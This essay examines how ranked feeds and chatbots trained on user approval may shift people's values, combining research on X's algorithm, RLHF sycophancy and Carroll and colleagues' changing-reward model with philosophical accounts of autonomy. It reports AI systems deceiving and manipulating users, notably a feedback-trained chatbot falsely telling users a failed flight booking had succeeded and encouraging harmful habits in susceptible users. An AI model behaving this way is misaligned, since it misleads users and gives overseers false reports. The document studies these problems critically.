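The effect sizes from 2023 were measured on a ranking system that X has since replaced. Elon Musk, X's owner, said that the ranking had been "purely AI" since November 2025, as Social Media Today reported when X published new code in January 2026. According to PPC Land, the engineers removed every hand-written feature and now rely on a transformer, the kind of model behind chatbots, that learns from each user's history of likes, replies and shares. The basic procedure is the same, according to xAI's *x algorithm*, the published description of the code. A model predicts engagement, and the system combines the predictions into a weighted score.

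Outsiders may now find it harder to detect a political lean in X's algorithm. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* notes that earlier versions contained readable references to Musk's posts and to the two parties, whereas any bias in the new version lies in what the model has learned.

X has also changed how it treats replies. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, acknowledged in August 2026 that angry replies had led the system to show people more of the posts that angered them. He said that since July it had given replies to friends' posts fifteen times their former weight, and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) reported his remarks but added that its writer's own feed suggested otherwise.

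X keeps changing the weights in its ranking algorithm. Peter Mick, a user who goes through each release, reported in December 2026 in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that X had begun checking for posts that fish for replies. The check is meant to deny those posts credit for the replies they get, though he could not confirm that X had started doing this. By his reading, a predicted "not interested" now cancels about 79 predicted likes. That gives users a way to object, and their continued use of the feed would be better evidence of approval if they knew about the button and used it. Gauthier and colleagues studied one version of the ranking during one summer, and the present version could have a weaker effect or push opinion in another direction.

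### From opinions to values, and from use to approval

Gauthier and colleagues measured opinions, which can change while a person's values stay the same, as with the writing assistant. The ranked feed showed people less news and more activist content, so a lower opinion of Zelensky could have come from something they read about him, whether or not it was true.

Party identity and feelings about the two parties, the measures closest to a lasting commitment, did not change. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that such identities may take longer to shift than an experiment of several weeks allows. That is possible, and the accounts people follow could keep influencing them for years. Someone who reads the same activists every day may eventually adopt their sense of what matters as well as their view of the news, though the experiment did not test for that.

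It is also unclear whether anyone approved of the change. The surveys covered how much people used X and how satisfied they were with their lives, and neither switch affected life satisfaction. The paper's listed outcomes do not include satisfaction with the feed or whether participants welcomed the shift in their own opinions. The nearest thing to endorsement is that people who switched the ranking on were five percentage points less likely to cut back on X, and some followed new accounts. Following an account is more deliberate than clicking, but people also do it out of habit or to monitor someone they dislike.

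## User approval as a training signal: the study of Claude conversations

People can approve of a chatbot more explicitly than of a feed, by pressing a thumbs-up button under its answer. Companies use judgements like this to train their chatbots, so one person's approval affects how a chatbot will answer her and everyone else in future. If talking to a chatbot changes what people value, their later approval would still be poor evidence that the change was good, and it would also train the chatbot to produce more changes of the same kind.

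### From ratings to behaviour

A chatbot begins as a language model that has learned to predict text. Developers then train it on human feedback, traditionally by showing raters two answers to the same request and asking which is better. From many such choices they build a preference model, a separate program that gives any answer a score. A common version assumes this relation between scores and choices:

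probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's score

If two answers have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of choosing either one, and a wider gap makes the choice more predictable. Developers fit the scores to raters' choices, then adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. During this last stage, the preference model's scores replace the raters' judgments and carry over any bias in them.

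One such bias is a preference for agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of existing comparisons, which found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's own views. When a chatbot flatters its users or agrees with them at the expense of accuracy as a result, researchers call it sycophancy.

Training can turn raters' slight preference for agreeable answers into a strong tendency in the chatbot. If raters who compare two equally good answers choose the more agreeable one 55% of the time, the formula gives that answer a score about 0.2 higher. Developers usually penalise a chatbot for straying from its original behaviour. If the strength of the penalty is β, training multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(0.2/β). With β at 0.1, that is a factor of about 7.4, so a chatbot that used to agree half the time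 would now agree 88% of the time.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces this route through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), from biased comparisons to a biased score to a more agreeable chatbot. Its proposed remedy stops agreement from rising during training while keeping the chatbot as close as possible to the one ordinary training would have produced.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal, which weakened the main one. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some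 testers had found the model slightly "off", but that users rated it well in trials and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback, and OpenAI promises to give long-term satisfaction more weight. This should help with users who enjoy flattery for a week and then tire of it, but not with users who come to value being flattered, because their long-term satisfaction would be high too.

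### A user whose values can change

A chatbot can win a user's approval by giving her what she already values or by changing what she values. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a mathematical model that allows for both. Most training methods treat a person's reward function, the rule by which she scores what happens, as fixed. In the dynamic-reward model, an AI system can change it. At each step, the system's action may alter the world, the user's state of mind, or both. After her reward function changes, she can give the same action a different score.

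In one of their examples, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries achieves this better than constantly urging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly without guilt and is truly satisfied. She now endorses the assistant's influence, though it would have horrified her at the start.

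In an invented example, a system interacts with a user over ten steps and can either leave her values alone or change them. Leaving them alone is worth 6 per step by her current values and would be worth 2 by the values she would have after a change. Changing them takes two steps, which are worth nothing by either set of values. The remaining eight steps are each worth 9 by her new values and 1 by her old ones.

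| Values used for scoring | Leave the user alone | Change the user |
|---|---|---|
| Her old values throughout | 60 | 8 |
| Her new values throughout | 20 | 72 |
| Whatever values she holds at each step | 60 | 72 |

The first two rows show the familiar conflict between the earlier and later standpoints. The last row is the one that matters for training. A system that collects feedback along the way receives each score from the user as she is at that moment, so it gets a higher total score by changing her. Nobody has to intend this, because training favours whatever gets the higher total.

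That row also assumes that a point is worth the same to both selves, which Pettigrew and Paul dispute. A company that adds up thumbs-up clicks in effect makes the same assumption, because it counts every click equally.

The result depends on how far ahead the system plans. Over n steps, leaving the user alone earns a reward of 6n and changing her earns 9(n − 2), so changing her earns more only if n is greater than 6. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for systems that can make one permanent change to a user's values. If the average reward after the change is higher than any the system could earn without it, the change is worthwhile over a long enough planning horizon.

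Shortening the horizon doesn't reliably fix the problem. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces the user's trust later, so a recommender that optimizes only one step ahead will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not.

### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's possible reward functions an AI system should serve. The table applies them to the invented user, assuming she would have kept her old values if the system had left her alone.

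| Rule | Result in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time: score each step by the values she holds then | Change her, 72 to 60 | Favours changing people who will be easier to please afterwards |
| Final: score every step by the values she ends with | Change her, 72 to 60 | Ignores what she thought before |
| Initial: score every step by the values she began with | Leave her alone, 60 to 8 | Locks in those values, good or bad |
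| Natural shifts: score by the values she would have had without the system | Leave her alone, 60 to 8 | Gives up on helping her improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time: score by current values, but forbid any influence on them | Leave her alone | Often allows the system to do nothing at all |
| Myopic: consider only the next step | Leave her alone, 6 to 0 | Allows quick influence such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
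| Privileged: score by one set of values chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| Unanimity: act only if every set of values she could come to hold rates the result at least as highly as inaction | Leave her alone | Often allows nothing but inaction |

Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback comes close to the final rule, because raters judge an answer after they have read it. They illustrate the danger with Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. Showing him some is worth −100 to him at first, but it converts him, and each later showing is worth +100. The total becomes positive after three steps under the real-time rule but after only one under the final rule, because the converted Bob also approves of the step that converted him.

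The initial rule protects Bob only if the developers record his preferences while he still dislikes conspiracy theories. If they record them after his conversion, the system will keep showing him the theories and will convert him again if he begins to doubt. Asking him again every month may not help, because he will ask for more of the theories.

The initial rule can also change people, as Carroll and colleagues show with a case adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it once he became one. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he now wants to stop. The natural-shifts rule does the same, since Derek would have kept his ambition if left to himself.

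Carroll and colleagues' own proposals include a unanimity rule, which they call ParetoUD. It lets a system influence people when all their possible selves would welcome the result. If several policies pass, it rules out any that is worse than another for some selves and better for none. However, the rule gives a veto to selves who may never exist. Suppose a small improvement to the chatbot raised its worth per step from 6 to 7 by the user's old values, but lowered it from 2 to 1 by the new values. The rule would forbid the improvement, even though nobody holds the new values and nobody will unless the system instils them. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very cautious. They suggest that if no action passes, it may be worth asking whether to build the system at all.

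The privileged rule selects values by whether they are right, regardless of when a person held them. A list of capabilities or a measure of health could serve as the standard, but the model provides no basis for choosing between them.

We can't identify the right rule from the numbers alone either. Suppose the invented user is a heavy drinker and the two worthless steps are withdrawal. Every score stays the same, but most people would now want the system to change her. Carroll and colleagues make this point by retelling Bob's story so that the influence seems desirable. They conclude that developers must either build very cautious systems or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. They remain fairly hopeful, because people can help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

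The model makes the problem look slightly harder than it is, because a person in it scores actions and outcomes but can't directly score a change from one reward function to another. Someone who wants to become more patient has a view about which changes in herself she would welcome, and a chatbot could ask her about them.

### Work that builds on the model

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to see how it would earn them. They started with a version of Meta's Llama that already had safety training, and used other language models to simulate the users.

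Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a flight-booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that they might not want to travel. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage harmful habits in users who rewarded encouragement. This happened even when only 2% of users were susceptible, and the chatbot still gave the others sensible advice. The trained chatbots often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

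The researchers wrote background details for the susceptible users that hinted at gullibility, and real people may be harder to tell apart. Most of the simulated users also had fixed tastes, so the experiment shows a chatbot finding the people whose approval is easiest to win, but doesn't show it changing their values. The researchers tested two remedies, and neither was fully effective. Adding more safety training raised scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

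Kanwal and Tran start from the dynamic-reward model and propose governing how people's preferences develop over time. They want preference changes to be coherent, well informed, protected against manipulation and endorsed on reflection, and to leave people with more power over their lives. A self-endorsing change automatically passes the endorsement test, so only the other conditions can rule it out. A limit on how fast a system may shift someone's preferences would still allow a large shift over the years. A limit on the total shift would prevent that, but it would also stop a therapy chatbot from helping someone who wants to change a great deal.

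*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines which changes in people's moral choices an AI system should follow. If a person changed her answers because she was still working out her view, the later answers are probably the ones to use. If she changed them because she had stopped considering all the information, the earlier ones may be better. Developers therefore need to know what caused a change before deciding whether to follow it, and they can't learn that from ratings.

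Training each chatbot on one person's feedback would not remove the problem. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for this kind of training but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts a user's wishes towards its own objectives and then appears to serve those wishes. A chatbot could lead users to want what suits the company's commercial aims, and the company could then see this as customer demand.

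### What people ask Claude to judge

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of real conversations on this subject. It examines how people use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Two of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The researchers sampled about 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 and looked for three ways Claude might disempower someone: by leading her to hold false beliefs, make inauthentic value judgements, or act against her own values. A judgement is inauthentic if it doesn't fit the deep principles she really holds. In their example, someone cares about a forest but gives in to unnoticed pressure from an assistant and concludes that economic needs should come first. To the philosophical question of what makes a principle someone's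 own, they answer that people must discover their values for themselves.

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion, because a transcript rarely reveals a person's deepest principles. For value judgements, they looked for users handing moral questions over to Claude. The researchers rated a conversation moderate if the user regularly treated Claude as the arbiter of right and wrong, and severe if she systematically let its judgement replace hers, for instance by saying that she trusted only its ethical guidance.

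One Claude model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding, and a stronger one rated the remaining 110,000 or so. In a test on only 50 conversations, the stronger model gave the same rating as a human in 74% of cases and came within one level in 96%. The ratings also involve a good deal of judgement.

Severe potential for distorted value judgements appeared in roughly 1 in 2,100 conversations, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 48,000 a day. The rate was 1 in 1,300 for false beliefs and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software development.

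In most of the value-judgement cases, users asked Claude for a verdict. They described a quarrel with a partner and asked whether they were wrong, and Claude called the partner "toxic" or "manipulative" or told the user to leave. Users rarely pushed back. Sharma and colleagues left out conversations in which Claude merely confirmed a moral judgement the user had already expressed, so their figures reflect users handing over a judgement more than Claude flattering them.

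### What users approved of and what they regretted

To find out how people felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues applied the same ratings to 563,612 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave 79.8% of all these conversations a thumbs-up. The table compares the flagged conversations with that baseline.

| Kind of distortion | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
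|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgements | Above baseline | Well below baseline |
| Actions | Above baseline | Well below baseline |

People who choose to rate a conversation may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more reserved answer. Timing may also explain part of the gap. Approval of all rated conversations rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, while the share with moderate or severe potential also rose. Flagged conversations therefore came disproportionately from months when approval was higher overall. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across subject areas, but a comparison within each month would be more convincing.

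The cases in the right-hand column are the study's closest evidence of later approval. Some people adopted elaborate conspiracy theories after Claude validated their suspicions, then ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. Most kept believing the theories and expressed no regret. Others sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted, and many immediately regretted it, some saying "It wasn't me".

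The study's definitions are much of the reason people appear to notice when they have acted out of character but not when they have been misled. The researchers counted someone as having acted against her values only if she said in the conversation that she regretted the action or that it did not reflect her own judgement. This excludes a woman who sent Claude's message and was delighted with the result, as well as one who regretted it a month later. The study therefore doesn't show that most people who send AI-drafted messages regret it. For false beliefs the researchers required no regret, so contented people could be counted.

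The rule for value judgements was even stricter. A case counted only if the user had adopted a moral position because of Claude and later disowned it for that reason. Sharma and colleagues found no such case in the 1.5 million conversations. The low approval in the table comes from the separate sample of rated conversations, where their classifier did flag some cases. These may be false alarms, because they had found no genuine example to check the classifier against.

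Finding none is very weak evidence about whether Claude changes people's values. The researchers saw each conversation on its own, and few people announce within one conversation that they have acquired a value and now reject it. More importantly, the instructions count it as "genuine moral learning" when a user has changed her position and thoughtfully accepts the new view as her own. A self-endorsing change would usually meet that description, even if Claude's flattery had caused it.

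The researchers let users decide whether a change in their own values was a distortion. It is hard to see what else they could have done with transcripts alone. If they had counted every welcome change of values as a distortion, they would have had to count the influence of every good teacher as one too. They could set aside a user's approval of conspiracy theories because the theories were false, but they had no comparable standard for a user's values.

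High ratings don't directly determine Claude's behaviour either. Developers now also train chatbots on other data, including examples generated from written principles. Sharma and colleagues tested an Anthropic preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and checked which ones the preference model scored highest. Choosing answers by score did not noticeably change the share that were disempowering, so the preference model neither reproduced users' apparent liking for such answers nor corrected for it.

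### People who want to defer

Sharma and colleagues also suggest that approval may be high simply because people want to defer. The researchers don't consider deference bad in itself, since children defer to their parents and some adults choose relationships in which another person has authority over them. Anthropic stresses that the users were not passive victims of manipulation, because they asked Claude what to do and whether they were wrong, and it answered. Anthropic therefore expects that making Claude less sycophantic will help but won't be enough.

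Someone exhausted by a custody dispute may reasonably want to be told what is fair, as people have long asked priests and older relatives to do. Refusing to answer, or asking what she thinks for the fifth time, could fail to respect what she wants.

Still, a thumbs-up shows at most that she was glad to get a verdict, not that the verdict fitted her values, which she may not have consulted. Earlier conversations may also have partly shaped her wish to defer, much as the ranking partly shaped which accounts X users chose to follow. A study of single conversations can't show whether she had this wish before those earlier conversations. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews, studies that follow people across many conversations, and randomised trials.

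### Experiments with flattering chatbots

Randomized experiments can at least show how people rate a chatbot that flatters them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared sycophantic with more balanced answers about conflicts between people, both in hypothetical cases and in live conversations. In both settings, participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality. They also placed more trust in the sycophantic model's competence and morals. Yet the sycophantic answers left them less willing to repair the conflict.

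The people who gave these ratings had just heard that they were in the right. If they believed it, the answer would seem accurate and fair to them, as the slanted writing assistant did to most of its users. A company that relied on such ratings would conclude that the flattering version was better, and would train on judgements that the flattery had helped to form.

Telling people about the flattery doesn't seem to solve this. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which warning labels changed how people saw a sycophantic chatbot but not how much it affected them. Among other things, the researchers asked participants whether they felt they should apologise, make amends or change something about themselves.

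The partisan warning about ChatGPT worked better, perhaps because that chatbot was contradicting people, whereas a user has nothing to resist when a chatbot takes her side. She may accept that it flatters people in general and still think it is right about her quarrel.

The effects can carry over into conversations with other people. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people talked to a chatbot before taking part in online discussions. Expressions of agreement made up 49% of the discussion when the chatbot had always agreed with them, and 31% when it had always opposed them. Open disagreement was fairly rare in every group. More agreement could mean that people had become friendlier or merely less critical, and the percentages don't show which.

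Unlike these experiments, *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) measured values in the strict sense. It gave 200 people, in four groups of 50, parts of a standard values questionnaire at three points, before and after conversations about dilemmas. Three of the groups talked to chatbots from different companies. The chatbot conversations shifted people's priorities towards values with a personal focus, which concern what happens to oneself more than what happens to others or to society.

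The shift was temporary, which is reassuring for people who consult a chatbot occasionally but less so for those who consult one every day, because their next conversation may begin before the effect of the last has worn off. That the shift faded also suggests that the chatbots changed which of their existing values people paid attention to more than they replaced any of those values.

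## The brainwashed professor: judging values by how they were acquired

Researchers who have no independent standard for someone's values can still apply a process test and ask how she came to hold them.

The philosopher Alfred Mele gave the best-known example in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann and Beth are philosophy professors at the same university. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Beth is equally talented, but after years of careful thought she has decided that other things matter more to her. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to identify the values that make Ann so industrious, then has brainwashers secretly install them in Beth and erase any competing values.

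Beth becomes devoted to her work almost overnight. The change surprises her, and she supposes that her old life had gone stale without her noticing. She reflects on her new values, finds nothing wrong with them, and embraces them wholeheartedly. Her explanation is sensible but mistaken, like the reasons Swedish participants gave for political opinions they had never expressed.

Ann and Beth now have the same devotion to work, reason equally well and approve of their lives to the same degree. Yet most people feel that Ann's devotion is her own and Beth's, in some sense, is not. If this is right, the difference must lie in the two women's pasts.

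### Why endorsement can't tell them apart

Philosophers discuss such cases in terms of autonomy, which means governing oneself by motives that are one's own. On Harry Frankfurt's influential account, a person's attitude towards a desire determines whether it is her own. A smoker may crave a cigarette but not want the craving to move him to smoke. If he gives in, he acts on a desire he doesn't identify with. If another smoker wholeheartedly wants to be moved by the craving, he has made it his own.

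By this standard, Beth's devotion is as much hers as Ann's is. The brainwashers gave her Ann's whole hierarchy of values, so they also supplied the standards she uses to approve of those values. Asking whether she approves of her approval doesn't help, because they may have supplied that too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes this regress, in which every level of approval needs a higher one to validate it.

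Frankfurt revised his account several times. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he appealed first to a person's "decisive commitments" and later to her satisfaction with her motives, which means she feels no restlessness or resistance when she acts on them. This stops the regress, but Beth isn't restless, so she would count as satisfied with her motives.

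Frankfurt was willing to accept the result. In a 2002 reply to the philosopher John Martin Fischer, he held that if a manipulator gives someone a whole new character, she is responsible for what she then does with it, since circumstances beyond our control shape all of us. He may be right about responsibility, but we can't use his account to decide whether a self-endorsing change was a loss, because anyone who wholeheartedly endorses their new values meets his standard.

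### Mele's condition: nobody went around her judgement

Mele's explanation is that the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her mental life, such as the ability to assess a value critically and decide whether to keep it. Ann had the chance to use hers as her devotion developed.

Bypassing a person's judgement doesn't always make her action unfree. De Marco (2021), in *Nonconsensual neurocorrectives, bypassing, and free action*, points out that indigestion or a spike in blood sugar can affect a decision this way, and hardly anyone thinks the person is then unfree. Philosophers who think bypassing can make an action unfree therefore count only substantial changes. One of them, Michael McKenna, adds that the person must be unable to get rid of the new attitude, or even weaken it, before she acts.

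Mele's recent version of the condition deals with Paul, a selfish father. As he sleeps, scientists give him the values of Pat, who made himself a devoted father through years of effort. Paul wakes up caring about his daughter and takes out a large loan for her first year at college. In the wording that De Marco quotes, someone does not act freely if four things are true, roughly as follows:

1. For years, his values ruled out even wanting to do this kind of thing.
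2. He was morally responsible for having those values.
3. Very recent bypassing, to which he did not consent and for which he is not responsible, suddenly and radically changed his values so that the act now attracts him.
4. As a result, either he cannot bring himself to do otherwise, although his reasoning is unimpaired, or he could do so only by drawing on other newly implanted values that are radically unlike his old ones.

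Paul meets all four conditions and Pat does not. Mele offers the conditions as enough to show that a person is unfree, so someone who does not meet all four could still be unfree for another reason.

Much depends on the words "recent", "suddenly" and "radically". In the invented example of a population that changes its way of life, people's score for the old way falls from 8 to 4. An overnight fall of that size would look like Paul's case. Spread evenly over ten years, it is about a thousandth of a point a day, which is probably less than the effect of a minor illness. One could treat the daily changes as a single large change, but ten years of ordinary life also add up to a large change, so someone would have to decide which influences to group together.

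### Christman's condition: she would not object to how it happened

John Christman, who also wrote the encyclopedia entry on autonomy, makes the person herself the judge of the process. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his original version from 1991. A person is autonomous in relation to a desire if:

- she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it;
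- nothing that inhibits self-reflection accounts for this lack of resistance;
- her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

In 2009 Christman replaced resistance with alienation. *Autonomous by default* (Quante 2012) quotes this version in full. The person has to be competent to act on the value and to reflect on it. We then imagine her reflecting on it under various conditions, with an adequate description of how she acquired it and nothing distorting her reflection. The value is hers unless she would feel and judge that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life.

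If the 1991 version refers to Beth as she was before the brainwashing, her new devotion fails, because she would have resisted the brainwashing had she known about it. The 2009 version refers to Beth as she looks back afterward. She might be so horrified to learn what the dean did that she gives up her twelve-hour days. But she would pass if she kept the values despite being furious with the dean, as someone can resent a bullying piano teacher and still love the piano.

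Christman deliberately made his test easy to pass. Few of us wholeheartedly approve of all our own traits, and he thinks an ironic acceptance of some inner conflict may be healthy. Quante replies that the test is now too easy. If only deep alienation disqualifies a value, a woman who has serious misgivings about one of her values still counts as autonomous, provided she can present a fairly settled sense of herself to other people.

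### Three ordinary histories

Brainwashers are rare, so the conditions are more useful if they can sort out commoner kinds of influence.

| History | Frankfurt: she endorses it | Mele: no substantial bypassing | Christman, 2009: no alienation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beth's brainwashing | Passes | Fails | Passes if she can live with the truth |
| A strict religious upbringing | Passes if she still believes wholeheartedly | Probably passes | Can differ between sisters |
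| Years of jewellery advertising | Passes | Passes, because the change is small | Usually passes |
| Six years with an AI-ranked feed | Passes | Unclear | Passes if he approves of the route |

Mele's four conditions hardly apply to a woman whose parents raised her in a strict church and who still believes at forty. At four, she had no long-standing values for her parents to overturn and few capacities for control that anyone could bypass. Her teenage years are harder to judge. De Marco reports Fischer's requirement that people have "a reasonable and fair opportunity" to filter a new attitude through their character and reasoning. If her parents punished every doubt, she probably didn't have that opportunity.

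On Christman's account, the answer depends on how she reacts to learning how she was raised. She may be grateful that her parents hid certain books from her, while her sister, raised in exactly the same way, may leave the church in disgust. The same process would then pass for one sister and fail for the other, which is odd for a test that is meant to judge the process.

The advertising case is easier. A couple have seen so many jewellery advertisements that a proposal without a diamond would seem half-hearted to them. Pictures that associate diamonds with love give no reason to buy one, so some of the influence probably bypassed their judgement. But they could drop the idea if money were short, and if they learned that jewellers had promoted the custom to sell stones, they might still happily buy the ring.

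In the third history, a man spends six years with an AI-ranked feed and comes to care more about national strength than about the tolerance he used to prize. He read the posts himself, argued with some of them and followed the accounts he liked, so he used his own capacities throughout. But he had no chance to assess the feed's selection of posts. He could judge every crime report in his feed with great care and still get a false idea of how common crime is. A newspaper editor also selects stories, but every reader gets the same ones and critics can see what is missing.

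Christman's test also requires an adequate description of the process, and there may not be one for this man. X's current ranking, for instance, depends mostly on what a model has learned. Even with a full description, he might conclude that the ranking had shown him what the newspapers were hiding. People seem more willing to credit an influence when they think well of its source, and he now shares his source's outlook.

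### Values that nobody chose

Everyone gets their first values from people they didn't choose, before they can assess those values. If that disqualified a value, it would also disqualify the standards adults later use to examine their upbringing, and nobody would have any values of their own.

In *1. Premise one*, part of a series of essays on how AI could change what people value, Nora Ammann (2023) argues that it is unrealistic to think children already have their adult values in latent form and that a good upbringing merely lets these unfold. A child who hates violence might become a pacifist, or might decide that only a powerful state can keep the peace. Either view would fit her early feelings, and which one she adopts depends partly on her experiences. So she does not yet have a finished self whose wishes her parents could consult.

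A better answer looks at what an upbringing leaves the child able to do later. Parents who encourage questions help build the capacities that Beth's brainwashers bypassed, so influence can't be a fault in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* quotes the legal scholar Jennifer Nedelsky as saying that relationships with parents, teachers and friends enable people to be autonomous. Kanwal and Tran add that many institutions shape preferences openly and on purpose. Schools try to make children value fairness, and public health campaigns try to make smokers want to stop.

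This answer has trouble with the philosopher Susan Wolf's example of JoJo, the son of a sadistic tyrant. JoJo grows up respecting his father, adopts his outlook and wholeheartedly approves of it. Boys with kind fathers often acquire their values in much the same way. Wolf holds that JoJo isn't free, because his upbringing has destroyed his ability to tell right from wrong. That seems correct, but we can say it only if we already know that his values are wrong. People who disagree about whether their society's new values are wrong couldn't settle the disagreement this way.

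### Asking someone who has already changed

The philosopher Paul Benson describes an eighteen-year-old student who does well and has many friends, but regularly feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look". She spends a lot of time and money on her hair and figure. Benson argues that she would not have resisted this preoccupation even if she had watched it develop, because the link between looks and worth was too deeply ingrained. Returning to Christman's 1991 version therefore wouldn't help. Unlike Beth, the student may never have held different standards.

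Christman can reply that social pressure has distorted her reflection, which his conditions forbid. But an investigator must then know which of her values count as distortions. If the distortions are the values she acquired through a bad process, the investigator must already be able to recognise bad processes, so Christman's test first needs something like Mele's. If values never count as distortions, a thorough enough change will always pass. This seems to be the most serious difficulty for Christman. He writes in his encyclopedia entry that it is unclear whether historical accounts escape the problems that arise for accounts like Frankfurt's.

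Partial changes are easier for the changed person to judge. De Marco discusses Judith, in whom manipulators implant one very strong desire, to punch her friend in the face. The rest of her mind is unchanged, so she will probably reject the desire when she thinks about it. Paul has no similar unaltered values to judge by, because implanted values guide his whole assessment.

Mele suggests that Paul could still come to own his new values. Suppose he had always valued his own happiness above everything, and the scientists left that value unchanged. Over the following year he discovers that nothing makes him as happy as his children do, so he embraces his new values because they serve that old one.

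An investigator could likewise judge a change by whichever earlier values survived it. Users of X's ranked feed, for instance, still had values that conflicted with what the ranking promoted. But this method works less well for Paul than Mele suggests. Paul's children make him happy because the scientists made him love them. If the scientists had made him love golf instead, his old concern for happiness would have given him the same reason to approve of golf. A surviving value provides an independent test of a change only if the change didn't also alter what satisfies that value.

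In *Unlearning Agency*, Metz looks for damage to the person instead. He discusses Heaven's Gate, an American cult in which several men volunteered for castration because of their beliefs. They were doing what they claimed to want, yet they seemed to be harming themselves. Metz attributes this to manipulation that undermines or destroys people's sense of self and competence as agents. Such damage is a good reason to distrust what cult members say about their own choices. That reason doesn't apply to Beth, who reasons as well as Ann does, or probably to most people whose culture has changed around them.

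### When nobody in particular was bypassed

Americans came to accept life insurance without a dean to brainwash them. Each buyer may have listened to an agent, looked at what the neighbours did and thought it over. Examining how each buyer came to accept it might reveal nothing wrong, even if the country would have rejected life insurance had its opponents been able to afford as many salesmen.

Relational accounts of autonomy pay more attention to this social background. Some are causal. Diana Meyers, for example, treats autonomy as a set of skills, including introspection and imagination, that an oppressive upbringing can stunt and a good education programme can revive. Others are constitutive, which means they treat social conditions as part of autonomy itself. Susan Brison requires a wide enough range of significant options. Marina Oshana requires real power over the direction of one's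 life, so on her view a medieval serf lacks autonomy no matter how clearly he thinks or how content he is.

Conditions like Brison's and Oshana's don't depend on the approval of the people whose values have changed, and they can apply to a whole population. An investigator could ask whether people were able to hear the case against a new custom and whether those who rejected it could still make a living.

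However, a person can lack power over her life and still have values of her own. Serene Khader (2020) writes that oppressed people both absorb and resist the norms that hold them down, and that feminists need an account of autonomy that acknowledges both. On constitutive accounts of autonomy, as she describes them, merely having to resist is evidence that a person's autonomy is compromised. Elizabeth Freeman had very little control over her life while she was enslaved, but her belief that she ought to be free was surely hers. We would be wrong to discount her testimony because of what her owners had done to her.

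Andrea Westlund avoids this by defining autonomy as readiness to answer to others. She imagines two women who both accept a subordinate role for religious reasons. Only the one who is prepared to respond to critics, even if they never convince her, is autonomous in Westlund's sense. Freeman would easily qualify, since she took her claim to court, where others could challenge it.

For a population, this would mean checking that critics exist and that people reply to them. A culture that has changed all at once may have few critics left. A ready answer also proves little, since Benson's student could probably defend her beauty routine fluently by the fashion industry's standards.

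### Good values from a bad process

Paul is a better father than he was, and his daughter is going to college. Few people would want the scientists to change him back, and doing so against his will would bypass him a second time.

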